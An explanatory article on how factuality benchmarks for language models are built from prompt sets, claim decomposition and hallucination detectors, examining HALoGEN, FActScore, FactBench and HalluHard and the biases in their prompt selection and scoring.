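# Factuality benchmarks built from prompt sets, claim decomposition and automatic hallucination detectors

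## What are the three parts of a factuality benchmark, and how do they fit together?

A factuality benchmark measures how much of what a language model writes is true, or at least supported by a source the testers trust. Its three parts are a fixed set of prompts for the model to answer, a program that splits each response into small claims, and a program that compares each claim with the trusted source. The result is a percentage, such as the share of claims in a model's biographies that Wikipedia supports. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to nine tasks, including summarising news articles, listing scientific references and writing Python programs. Claims that fail the comparison count as hallucinations, a word that researchers use in two senses.

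### Two senses of hallucination

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a summarisation researcher would probably call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher in general question answering would not, because it is true.

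The sense of "hallucination" used in summarisation is the older one. In machine translation, the word described output that was detached from the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as containing a hallucination if any part of it is unsupported by the document. A hallucination is intrinsic if it garbles information from the document and extrinsic if it adds information from outside. In one of the paper's examples, a model summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith entering the race for London mayor and dated the election to 2016. The year is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives it.

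Researchers disagree about whether a true claim that goes beyond the supplied text should count against the model. Maynez and colleagues accept such claims because a good summary can draw on background knowledge. For tasks with a supplied text, Ravichander and colleagues count every claim that the text does not entail against the model, even if the claim is true. (A text entails a claim when the text, if true, makes the claim true.) This strict rule is much easier to automate because the check is closed, meaning that the detector needs only the text. The lenient rule requires an open check, in which somebody has to find out, for example, whether an election really took place in 2016.

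In the second sense, a hallucination is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world. A prompt such as "Tell me a bio of Rafael Nadal" supplies no text to be faithful to, so the model has to draw on its training or on a search engine. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the terms that many researchers now use for the two senses, faithfulness (adherence to a supplied context) and factuality (correctness against the world). HALoGEN's definition covers both.

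*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's own training data, and treats conflict with the world as a separate problem. In its example, a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 is asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

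This distinction has some merit, because a model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing anything more, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new information. But the definition is hard to turn into a detector, because the developers of many models do not release their training data. Bang and colleagues instead draw questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Other benchmarks use Wikipedia to represent the world rather than the training data, so the two definitions should mostly agree on facts that have not changed recently.

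Liu and colleagues try to bring all these usages under one scheme. They argue that any definition of hallucination presupposes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world that the model is given, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. The Holmes reply is a hallucination if the policy lets the supplied text override everything else, but not if it lets real-world facts override the text. In a working benchmark, most of this is settled by the choice of *knowledge source*, the text, database or list that the detector consults. A hallucination is then a claim in a response that the knowledge source does not support, which covers both senses.

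### From whole responses to single claims

A grader can mark the answer to a short factual question right or wrong, but long responses are harder to mark this way. In *FActScore*, a study of machine-written biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If one unsupported piece made the whole response wrong, nearly every long response would be marked wrong. Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with two thirds of its claims supported and the other with a tenth, and both would score zero under this rule. They also reject a middle label of "partial support" because annotators may interpret it differently and disagree.

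Some formal work still uses all-or-nothing labels. Liu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if any claim in it is false. One of their examples is a reply that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Jon Fosse won it) and adds, correctly, that Murakami writes about alienation and surrealism. This is reasonable as a definition, but it gives the reply the same label as one in which every claim is false, and a benchmark that compares models needs to distinguish the two.

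Min and colleagues therefore score each atomic fact separately, where an atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Other tasks need other units, such as the title of a cited paper or the name of an imported software package. "Atomic claim" is a convenient name for all of these units.

Dividing responses into smaller units makes the score fairer but takes much more work to check. Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography contained an average of 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and cost about $4 to check, even though a language model had already drafted the list of claims for the annotators to correct. At that price, checking by hand the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost about $26,000. Ravichander and colleagues scored about 150,000 responses (10,923 prompts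 for each of 14 models), which would cost roughly $600,000 at $4 each. That is surely an overestimate, since looking up a Python package takes far less time than checking a biography, but much of the cost would recur with every new model.

The automatic alternative grew out of research on summaries. Researchers used to score summaries mainly with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) describes a manual inspection of 200 machine-written summaries, which found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them, a kind of error that ROUGE does not check for. Falke et al. (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried to detect such errors by testing whether the article entails the summary, but found that off-the-shelf entailment models were not yet good enough. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019),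 in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker for this task on sentences that they took from source documents and altered by rule. Maynez and colleagues then collected human judgements on the summaries of 500 articles and found that entailment tracked those judgements more closely than ROUGE did.

FActScore applied the idea to text written without a supplied document. It takes claims from a biography and checks them against Wikipedia instead of a supplied article. Wikipedia is too long to fit in a prompt, so a retrieval step first fetches relevant passages, and a language model then judges each claim against them. HALoGEN, which Ravichander and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2025, extended the design to many tasks, including some where the claims are not sentences.

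### Prompt set, decomposition engine, detector

In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues give each part a letter. The prompt set, $X$, is the fixed collection of requests that every model under test receives. The decomposition engine, $D$, takes a response $y$ and returns a list of atomic claims, $D(y)$. The detector, $V$, which they also call a verifier, takes a claim and labels it supported or not supported. HALoGEN includes the knowledge source in $V$, while Min and colleagues give it a separate letter, $C$, because they hold that a claim counts as supported only relative to a source that readers trust.

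The parts run in sequence, and each uses the previous one's output. In summarisation, for instance, $V$ receives one claim and the article, without the rest of the summary. If $D$ skips a claim, $V$ cannot flag it, and if $D$ garbles one, $V$ evaluates a claim that the model never wrote.

Here is an invented case. The prompt is "Tell me a bio of Ines Varholm", and the knowledge source is an encyclopaedia entry which gives Varholm as a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1931, who taught at the University of Oslo and studied mosses. The model under test responds:

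> Ines Varholm was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1934. She taught at the University of Oslo and won the Brandt Medal for her work on mosses.

$D$ turns the two sentences into seven claims, and $V$ checks each against the entry.

| Claim | Encyclopaedia entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varholm was Norwegian | same | supported |
| Varholm was a botanist | same | supported |
| Varholm was born in Bergen | same | supported |
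| Varholm was born in 1934 | 1931 | not supported |
| Varholm taught at the University of Oslo | same | supported |
| Varholm worked on mosses | same | supported |
| Varholm won the Brandt Medal | no mention of a medal | not supported |

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

$$\text{factual precision}(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } D(y) \text{ that } V \text{ marks as supported}}{\text{number of claims in } D(y)} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

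The hallucination rate is the remainder, 2/7 or about 29%. If the unit were whole sentences, the response would have scored zero out of two, because each sentence contains one hallucinated claim.

The 71% depends on $D$ and $V$ as well as the model. For the same response, if $D$ had kept "born in Bergen in 1934" as one claim, there would be six claims with four supported, and the precision would fall to 67%. With the original claims, if $V$ had also consulted a list of medal winners and Varholm was on it, the precision would rise to 86%.

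The two failures also differ in kind, because the entry contradicts the birth year but only omits the medal. HALoGEN's entailment check gives a yes or a no, so both count as hallucinations. FActScore's annotators similarly marked a claim about the actress Julia Faye's part in *Cleopatra* as not supported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. Liu and colleagues allow a third verdict, "unknown", and do not count it as a hallucination, so under their rule only the birth year would count against the model. A strict detector is defensible when the source is close to complete, but with a patchy source it will penalise models for true claims that the source omits.

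If the prompt had included the encyclopaedia entry and asked for a summary, the verdicts and the arithmetic would be the same, but the medal would be a hallucination even if Varholm had really won it. In the open question, the benchmark's verdict on the medal would be wrong if Varholm had won it.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim carries equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. Equal weighting is the hardest to defend, because a birth year that is three years out lowers the score of a Varholm biography as much as an invented prize. Factual precision also does not penalize omissions, so a model that wrote only "Ines Varholm was a Norwegian botanist" would score 100%.

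### HALoGEN's nine tasks

The table lists the three parts Ravichander and colleagues used for each task. GPT-3.5 is a model from OpenAI, and the Llama models are from Meta. Semantic Scholar is a search index of academic papers, and the Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public catalogue of add-on software for the Python programming language.

| Task | Right response | Prompts | Unit checked | Extraction | Knowledge source |
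|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | answer | 1,085 | imported package | pattern matching on import statements | PyPI, then Python's own module index |
| Summarisation | answer | 1,278 | short factual sentence | GPT-3.5 | news article in the prompt |
| Simplification | answer | 1,000 | short factual sentence | GPT-3.5 | passage in the prompt |
| Biographies | answer | 682 | short factual sentence | FActScore's decomposition step | Wikipedia |
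| Yes/no questions with a justification | answer | 1,500 | the yes or no, and each factor, senator or flight in the justification | pattern matching and Llama-2-70B | answers known from the construction of the question; flights in the prompt |
| Counting questions with a justification | answer | 1,014 | the number, and each listed item | Llama-2-70B and pattern matching | ready-made lists, such as planets or US states |
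| Scientific attribution | refusal | 1,780 | title of a cited reference | Llama-3.3-70B and pattern matching | Semantic Scholar |
| Historical events | refusal | 1,500 | the response as a whole: does it confirm a meeting? | none | lifespans of the two people |
| False presuppositions | refusal | 1,084 | listed item | Llama-2-70B | ready-made lists, as above |
| **Total** | | **10,923** | | | |

The tasks differ a lot in how much work the detector has to do. In the yes/no task, 500 prompts ask whether a number is prime, and all the numbers are. A "no" is therefore wrong, as is any factorisation given with it, and nothing needs to be looked up. Another 500 prompts list one-way flights and ask for a route that does not exist, so any flight in the answer can be checked against the list in the prompt. For code, $V$ looks up a name in an index.

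Summarisation and simplification need a judgement about meaning, so for these tasks $V$ is a language model that receives a passage and a claim and answers yes or no. Ravichander and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as this judge in their main text but give Llama-3.1-70B as an example in their appendix, so it is not entirely clear which model produced which verdicts. Of the nine tasks, only the code task needs no language model for either extraction or checking. The other eight rely at some point on the same kind of system that the benchmark tests, so their scores depend on that system's accuracy.

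For each task, Ravichander and colleagues fix a single source of truth. They concede that there can be more than one truth, that databases conflict, and that someone else could reach other verdicts by picking another source or reading the same one differently. Using one source holds every model to the same standard, but the verdicts can be wrong where that source has gaps. One of their examples of hallucination is a response that cites web pages of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control on how the coronavirus spreads. Such pages may well have existed, but the source used to check them was an index of academic papers, which is unlikely to list them.

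Six of the tasks, with 6,559 prompts, call for an answer. The prompts in the other three, 4,364 or about 40% of the total, have no true answer, so the model should refuse or correct the premise. One such prompt asks about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Others ask for more items than exist, such as three planets whose names end in "a", or for references that support a false claim.

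Factual precision does not work well for tasks where the model should refuse to answer. A perfect refusal may contain no claims to check, and the formula then divides zero by zero. So HALoGEN also uses a refusal classifier $R$, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I am not familiar with" and applies extra rules for each refusal task. $R$ and the verifier $V$ can give conflicting results for the same response. If a model backs a false medical claim with the title of a real paper, $V$ finds the title in Semantic Scholar and passes it, although the model should have refused. HALoGEN does not check whether the paper supports the claim, which Ravichander and colleagues leave to future work.

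## How should the prompts be chosen?

A factuality score is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the designers put in the set. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the prompts belongs to group $k$, and the model's factual precision on that group is $s_k$. Leaving refusals aside, the overall score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The values of $s_k$ depend mostly on the model, but the benchmark's designers choose the weights $w_k$, often unintentionally. They usually take prompts from lists of entities, existing datasets, a language model asked to write them, or logs of real conversations.

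### Lists of entities

The simplest method is to fill one template with names, as Min and colleagues did for their biographies. For the biographies that people checked by hand, they drew 183 names from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and included only people with a Wikipedia page. They sampled evenly across 20 groups, which combined five bands of fame with four world regions. They measured fame by the person's mentions in Wikipedia or the views of the person's page, whichever was larger. The lowest band covers counts below 100, and the highest starts at 100,000.

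ChatGPT's factual precision was 80% for the most famous people Min and colleagues asked about and 16% for the most obscure. Its overall score was 58%, but a different choice of names could have produced almost any score between those two figures. With nine famous people for every obscure one, the score would have been about 74%, and with the ratio reversed, about 22%.

Some of this fall might come from Wikipedia, because its pages on obscure people leave more out. To test this, Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in the two most obscure bands, searched the whole web for evidence, and found support for three. If that share holds for the most obscure band, ChatGPT's precision there was about 24% rather than 16%, still far below 80%. Even PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, lost half of its precision between the most famous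 people and the most obscure.

The 58% therefore describes an even mix of famous and obscure people. Users probably ask about famous people much more often than that, while most people with Wikipedia pages are probably obscure, so the figure doesn't represent either population well. But the bands are explicit, so anyone who knows roughly whom their users ask about can reweight the results. HALoGEN's biographies task reuses 682 of Min and colleagues' names, so its results need to be interpreted with the same care. Both sets also leave out everyone without a Wikipedia page. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations on specialised subjects, cites evidence that models hallucinate more about entities that have no page.

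### Existing datasets

For HALoGEN's code task, Ravichander and colleagues took questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. They picked 50 subject areas, from sorting and recursion to robotics and quantum computing, and kept questions about Python that contained the words "how to", such as "How to stack columns to rows in Python?" They then placed each question inside an instruction to write a Python program that uses modules, packages or libraries.

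This method has the advantage that real people wrote the questions for their own reasons rather than to test a model. The results describe public questions about Python in the chosen subjects, but the added instruction to use a library distorts them. A programmer who asks how to sort a list doesn't usually insist on a library, so the instruction probably leads models to import more packages than they otherwise would.

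Restricting the task to Python also affects the measured hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues tested models on four programming languages and counted the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or argument. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, the share was 29% in Python, 47% in R, 62% in Elixir and 63% in Scala. Elixir and Scala have much smaller communities than Python, so this looks like the rarity effect again. The low hallucination rates on HALoGEN's code task, such as 4% for GPT-4, may not carry over to less popular languages.

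### Prompts written by a model

A language model can write thousands of prompts cheaply. LongFact (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people chose 38 topics for LongFact and a language model then wrote 2,280 prompts, an average of 60 per topic.

It is hard to say which population such prompts represent, because they reflect the topics the designers thought of and the requests a language model tends to write about them, which may differ greatly from what users type. The model may also write about well-known things. Fan and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind tend to rely on topics with extensive web coverage, and that hallucination rates on LongFact have become very low. Because ChatGPT's precision fell steeply with rarity, we expect well-covered topics to inflate scores.

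Designers can control this by giving the writing model something obscure to work from. For HalluHard's research questions, Fan and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the abstracts of published papers, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. For the medical questions, they gave it clinical guidelines. Experts in each field then reviewed the results. This is better than leaving the model to choose, but an obscure source can still lead to a question about something well known. One of HalluHard's research questions asks how survival analysis handles censored observations, which is textbook material whichever paper it came from.

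### Logs of real use

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took the first message of each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. They then filtered these messages in several steps.

| Step | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Take distinct English prompts of at least 32 characters | 516,771 |
| Remove anonymised prompts, duplicates and near-duplicates | 294,333 |
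| Group prompts by topic and drop those that fit no group | 151,631 |
| Keep prompts whose answers a web search could check | about 70,000 |
| Keep prompts that two language models rated as useful | about 4,200 |
| Keep prompts whose logged responses had the highest hallucination scores, and inspect them by hand | 1,000 |

The 1,000 prompts in FactBench cover 150 topics. The largest are travel itineraries (8.9%), medical questions (6.5%) and recipes (4.9%). A test designer would probably not have given travel plans so much weight, which is a good reason to look at logs when choosing prompts.

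These are real requests, but far from a random sample. Only about one in 300 of the cleaned prompts survived the filters. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues dropped the 48.5% of prompts that fitted no topic, to exclude overly specific, niche requests. Models tend to do worst on niche subjects, so this step probably made the benchmark easier, while the last step deliberately made it harder. As a result, nobody can use a FactBench score to calculate the hallucination rate that ordinary users encounter.

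### Prompts kept because a model failed on them

Choosing prompts that a particular model failed on can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each hallucinate on 20% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. A designer keeps only the prompts A failed on and then tests both models. If A gives the same responses as before, it fails on 100% of the set while B fails on 20%, although the two are equally reliable. If A's responses vary between attempts, it will do somewhat better because some of its original failures were due to chance, but the comparison will still be unfair.

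FactBench avoids the crudest form of this bias because the logged responses came from models of 2023 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested newer ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A weaker form is still possible because a new model may fail on the same kinds of prompts as its predecessor. The candidates for the Hard tier, one of three in the benchmark, were prompts that had gone to OpenAI's models (1,024 prompts) or Anthropic's (1,181). If newer models do share their predecessors' failures, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should do worse relative to their rivals in the Hard tier than in the Easy tier.

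Among the seven models, GPT-4o rose from third in the Easy tier to first in the Hard tier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to third. This is mild evidence that the prompts aren't heavily biased against these two models, although both may be better at hard questions, which would hide a bias. A cleaner test would be to run the same seven models on a random sample of the 4,200 candidate prompts and see whether the ranking changes.

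The hallucination score used for selection has side effects of its own. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' detector gives each checkable claim in a response $R$ one of three labels, and the score is

$$H(R) = \frac{|US| + 0.5\,|UD|}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

where $US$ is the set of unsupported claims, $UD$ the set of undecidable ones and $V$ the set of all checkable claims. The square root favours prompts that draw long responses. A response with 25 claims, 5 of them unsupported, scores 5/5 = 1. A response with 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, scores 10/10 = 1 as well, although its error rate is half as high. The selection also rewards prompts whose answers are hard to check. When annotators looked at 570 undecidable claims, 57% turned out to be true. Requests for itineraries and recommendations tend to produce long lists of claims that are partly matters of taste, so the formula may be one reason why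 they are so common in the final set.

The tiers also need careful interpretation, because a prompt's tier depends on which model the user happened to be talking to. Prompts sent to strong models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 are in the Hard tier, and prompts sent to weak models are in the Easy tier, on the reasoning that a prompt a strong model gets wrong is probably difficult. The labels do seem to reflect difficulty, because all seven models did better on easier tiers. GPT-4o's factual precision, for instance, was 76% on Hard prompts, 81% on Moderate ones and 92% on Easy ones. However, the minimum usefulness rating was 4 for Hard prompts and 5, the maximum, for Easy ones. Two of the criteria for that rating were clarity and general interest, so part of the gap between tiers may come from the Easy prompts being clearer and more general.

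### Prompts with no true answer

HALoGEN's three refusal tasks use different kinds of false premise. For the historical events task, Ravichander and colleagues used a list of 400 people to make 1,500 pairs whose lives did not overlap, and asked models about each pair's "famous meeting". For the false presuppositions task, they used 13 lists to write requests for more items than exist. For the scientific attribution task, they made 800 false claims from Hetionet, a database of biological relationships, and 817 from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The other 162 claims in this task came from two collections of false scientific and medical claims.

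The table gives the percentage of these prompts that some of the models answered when they should have refused. These models all came out before 2025, so the numbers are of historical interest only.

| Model | References for false claims | Impossible meetings | Impossible lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 4% | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | 73% | 0% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 68% | 33% |
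| Alpaca 7B | 3% | 87% | 70% |

The type of false premise makes a big difference. GPT-4 never described an impossible meeting, but it supplied references for nearly half of the false claims. Mistral 7B described most of the meetings but had the lowest rate of all 14 models on impossible lists. Alpaca's low rate of 3% may just reflect trouble following the instruction, since it produced only 112 references in response to 1,780 prompts, and Ravichander and colleagues count a response with no references as a refusal.

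Prompts with a false premise appeal to designers because they can grade the answers without looking anything up. The designer knows that the premise is false, so any answer that accepts it is a hallucination. Some designers go further and invent the subject. Bang and colleagues, for example, ask models about things that do not exist and measure how often the models provide information about them anyway.

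Fan and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether invented subjects are a good stand-in for real ones that a model knows little about. They wrote 350 short questions. Geography, history and science had 50 each, all about extremely obscure or invented facts. Arts and research had 100 each, half about invented items and half about real but obscure ones, with the same question templates for both. The real items were papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. One question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work by an invented artist.

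In both arts and research, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item leaves enough of a trace in the training data for the model to try an answer but not enough to get it right, whereas an invented item leaves no consistent trace. A guess about a real item also has some chance of being correct, so training may reward it. Models may also recognize that some names are invented, since a title like "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" is the kind that a language model would make up.

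If the result generalises, a benchmark built only on invented items will make models look safer than they are. A model could decline to answer every question about invented paintings and still make up the dimensions of real ones, which users are much more likely to ask about. The evidence covers only two subject areas with 50 questions of each kind, and a single model's rate on 50 questions has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. But it agrees with the results on biographies, where ChatGPT wrote about obscure people and got most of the claims wrong. Designers who want to measure abstention should probably include both kinds of item and report the results separately.

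### Questions that all have the same answer

A more basic problem with HALoGEN's yes/no task is that every question of a given type has the same right answer. The answer is "yes" for all 500 questions about primes, and "no" for the 500 flight questions and the 500 about whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a given college.

A program that answered "no" to everything would be right on 1,000 of the 1,500 questions, or 67%. No model in the study did that well. The best, a small open model from 2023 called RedPajama 3B, had a utility score of 0.61, while GPT-4 scored 0.14. (On this task, utility is roughly the share of a response that is correct, with refusals counting as zero.) RedPajama 3B is very unlikely to actually be better than GPT-4 at reasoning about primes, senators and flights, given that its hallucination rate on biographies was 68%, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

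A likely explanation is that RedPajama 3B had a habit of answering "no". If a model answers "no" with probability $p$ whatever the question, its expected share of correct answers is

$$\frac{1}{3}(1-p) + \frac{2}{3}p = \frac{1+p}{3}$$

This equals 0.61 when $p$ is about 0.83. A model that answered at random, with "no" five times out of six, would therefore match RedPajama's score.

The same formula never goes below 0.33, so a single habit cannot explain GPT-4's 0.14. GPT-4 must have answered "no" to most of the primes and "yes" to most of the other questions. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime, so "no" is the best guess for a model that can't factorise them. "Yes" is also a reasonable guess when the question is whether a state has ever had a senator from a popular college. These guesses would do well on a natural mix of questions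 but fail on a set from which the designers had removed every case where the guesses are right.

This account is an inference from the totals, and separate results for primes, senators and flights would settle it, but Ravichander and colleagues' counts of individual claims fit it. Hallucinations made up 71% of the claims in RedPajama 3B's responses to this task and 73% of those in GPT-4's. RedPajama's score is much better only because the benchmark averages over responses, and RedPajama's correct responses were shorter than its wrong ones. We would expect this if the model often answered only "no" for senators, which is correct, and added made-up factors when it answered "no" for primes.

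Something similar has happened before with questions from the same source. Citing *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March 2023 and only 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as a collapse in ability. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* then described a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. According to the essay, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the model's default guess had changed but its ability was equally poor in both months.

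The essay may overstate its case. A later version of the paper included composite numbers, and the March model scored 84% on the mixture, compared with the 50% that a constant answer would score. But the paper also gives an example in which the March model wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 and called it prime, though it equals 3 × 1,441. Either way, a test with only primes could not show whether the model had become worse at identifying primes or had only changed the answer it usually gave.

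The questions in HALoGEN's yes/no task come from research on how a wrong first answer leads a model to invent a justification for it, and they suit that purpose well. Adapting them for ranking models would be easy. The senator questions were made by pairing every state with twelve colleges and deleting the pairs for which the answer was "yes", so those pairs could be restored. If each group had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

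HALoGEN's prompts about impossible meetings have the same weakness, since a model that denied every meeting would get a perfect score. GPT-4's 0% could reflect knowledge of when people lived or a tendency to reject any prompt containing the phrase "famous meeting". Adding some real meetings, such as Goethe's with Napoleon in 1808, would show which it was.

### Leakage and refreshing the prompts

Once a prompt set is public, it can end up in the training data of later models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give this as a main reason for replacing prompts regularly. The risk depends on the task. A biography test is still valid for a model trained on Wikipedia, because the test is meant to measure whether the model has learned those facts. For prompts with short, fixed answers, a model can memorise the answers without being able to work them out. Refusal prompts seem especially exposed, because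 all 1,500 of HALoGEN's meeting prompts share one template. A developer could improve a model's score by training it to reject that template, without making it more careful elsewhere.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues plan to update FactBench every year with new prompts from chat logs. They would remove old prompts on topics that the new ones cover and run the rest through the latest models to check that they are still difficult. This keeps the benchmark hard, but it could bring back the selection bias in a stronger form. If designers keep the prompts that today's models fail and then rank today's models on them, the models used for selection will be at a disadvantage. Designers could avoid this by using some models only for selection.

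Bang and colleagues generate new test questions automatically, so there is no fixed list to leak, although a developer can still train on questions from the same generator. They ran each model three times to check that the results were stable.

Refreshing the prompts makes scores from two editions incomparable unless somebody runs the same models on both. New prompts may also concern events after a model's training ended, in which case a wrong answer may only mean that the model is out of date. Fan and colleagues deliberately used papers published up to 2023 and guidelines available before 2023 so that the models under test were likely to have seen them. A benchmark that tests what models do with knowledge they could have learned needs to ask new questions about old facts.

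## How is a response divided into claims, and what goes wrong?

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, and the total depends on how the response is decomposed. Two decomposition engines can give the same response different scores even if the detector makes no mistakes.

### Rules for fixed units, language models for prose

If the claims have a fixed form, a short program can extract them. In HALoGEN's code task, Ravichander and colleagues search each response for import statements, so the line `import numpy as np` gives the claim that a package called numpy exists. The search returns the same list every time and cannot add a package that isn't in the response. Its faults are predictable. For example, programmers import OpenCV as cv2, but PyPI lists it as opencv-python, so a checker that looks up import names needs a table of such pairs.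 A program that calls a made-up function from a real package will also pass, because the search extracts only package names.

Rules work less well on prose. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested PredPatt, a program that uses a sentence's grammar to extract its statements. A language model then turned the extracted fragments into full sentences. A sentence about John Nash's degrees produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights produced "Rights are civil". Only 86% of PredPatt's claims followed from the original sentence, compared with 94% to 98% when a language model handled the whole process. Most benchmarks therefore use a language model for prose.

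### How FActScore divides a biography

Min and colleagues split each biography into sentences and instructed InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, to break each sentence into independent facts. The prompt included eight worked examples. These seem to matter more than the instruction, because Wanner and colleagues tried two wordings of the instruction with the same examples and got identical claims for the Nash sentence.

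For the biographies that people checked by hand, one group of annotators corrected the model's list of claims and another group labelled the corrected claims. Scoring claims rather than sentences separates the supported and unsupported facts within a sentence, and it also makes the score less sensitive to a single error. An average ChatGPT biography had about 8 sentences and 35 claims, so one unsupported sentence would lower the score by 12.5 percentage points, while one unsupported claim lowers it by about 3.

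The annotators could also label a claim irrelevant, and these claims have a surprisingly large effect on the scores. Min and colleagues report that, averaged over all prompts, 50.0% of ChatGPT's output was supported, 27.5% was unsupported and 8.3% was irrelevant, while ChatGPT declined the other 14.2% of prompts. Its published score of 58.3% equals 50.0 divided by 85.8, the percentage of prompts it answered, so irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator and counted as failures. The table shows approximate scores without irrelevant claims.

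| System | Published factual precision | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% |

Counting irrelevant claims as failures is reasonable for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because most of theirs depended on an earlier unsupported claim, as when a model invents a prize in a biography and then describes the ceremony. PerplexityAI, however, often copied search results that had nothing to do with the person. That is a fault, but it isn't fabrication, so PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% doesn't mean that it made up 28.5% of its claims.

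### What a good set of claims looks like

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose three criteria for extracted claims. Entailment means that if the source text is true, every extracted claim must be true. Coverage means that the claims capture all the checkable information in the text and leave out the rest. Decontextualisation means, roughly, that a reader can understand each claim without the surrounding text.

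One way to measure coverage is to divide a sentence into elements. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, and one uncheckable element, that the flag is iconic. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly identifies that the sentence contains facts, but it includes the uncheckable element and omits both numbers.

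For decontextualisation, they argue that human judgements of whether a claim stands alone are unreliable, so they test the effect of missing context instead. For a claim $c$, they write a version $c_{max}$ that contains all the context the source text provides. They then search for evidence for each version separately and run the detector on both. Missing context matters if the two versions get different verdicts. For example, one of their claims is that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by stopping the recount in Florida. Leaving out the court's name doesn't matter here because only one court fits.

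Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately leave out atomicity, the requirement that each claim be as small as possible, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting claims. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim about each state, but it can also yield "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

They then compared four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract and grade the claims. Their own method, Claimify, rewrites each sentence to keep only the checkable parts, resolves ambiguous words, discards the sentence if it can't resolve them, and then extracts claims. SAFE is the fact-checking method Wei, Yang and colleagues published with LongFact, and DnD comes from another paper by Wanner. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published in 2024,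 extracts only claims that evidence could settle.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
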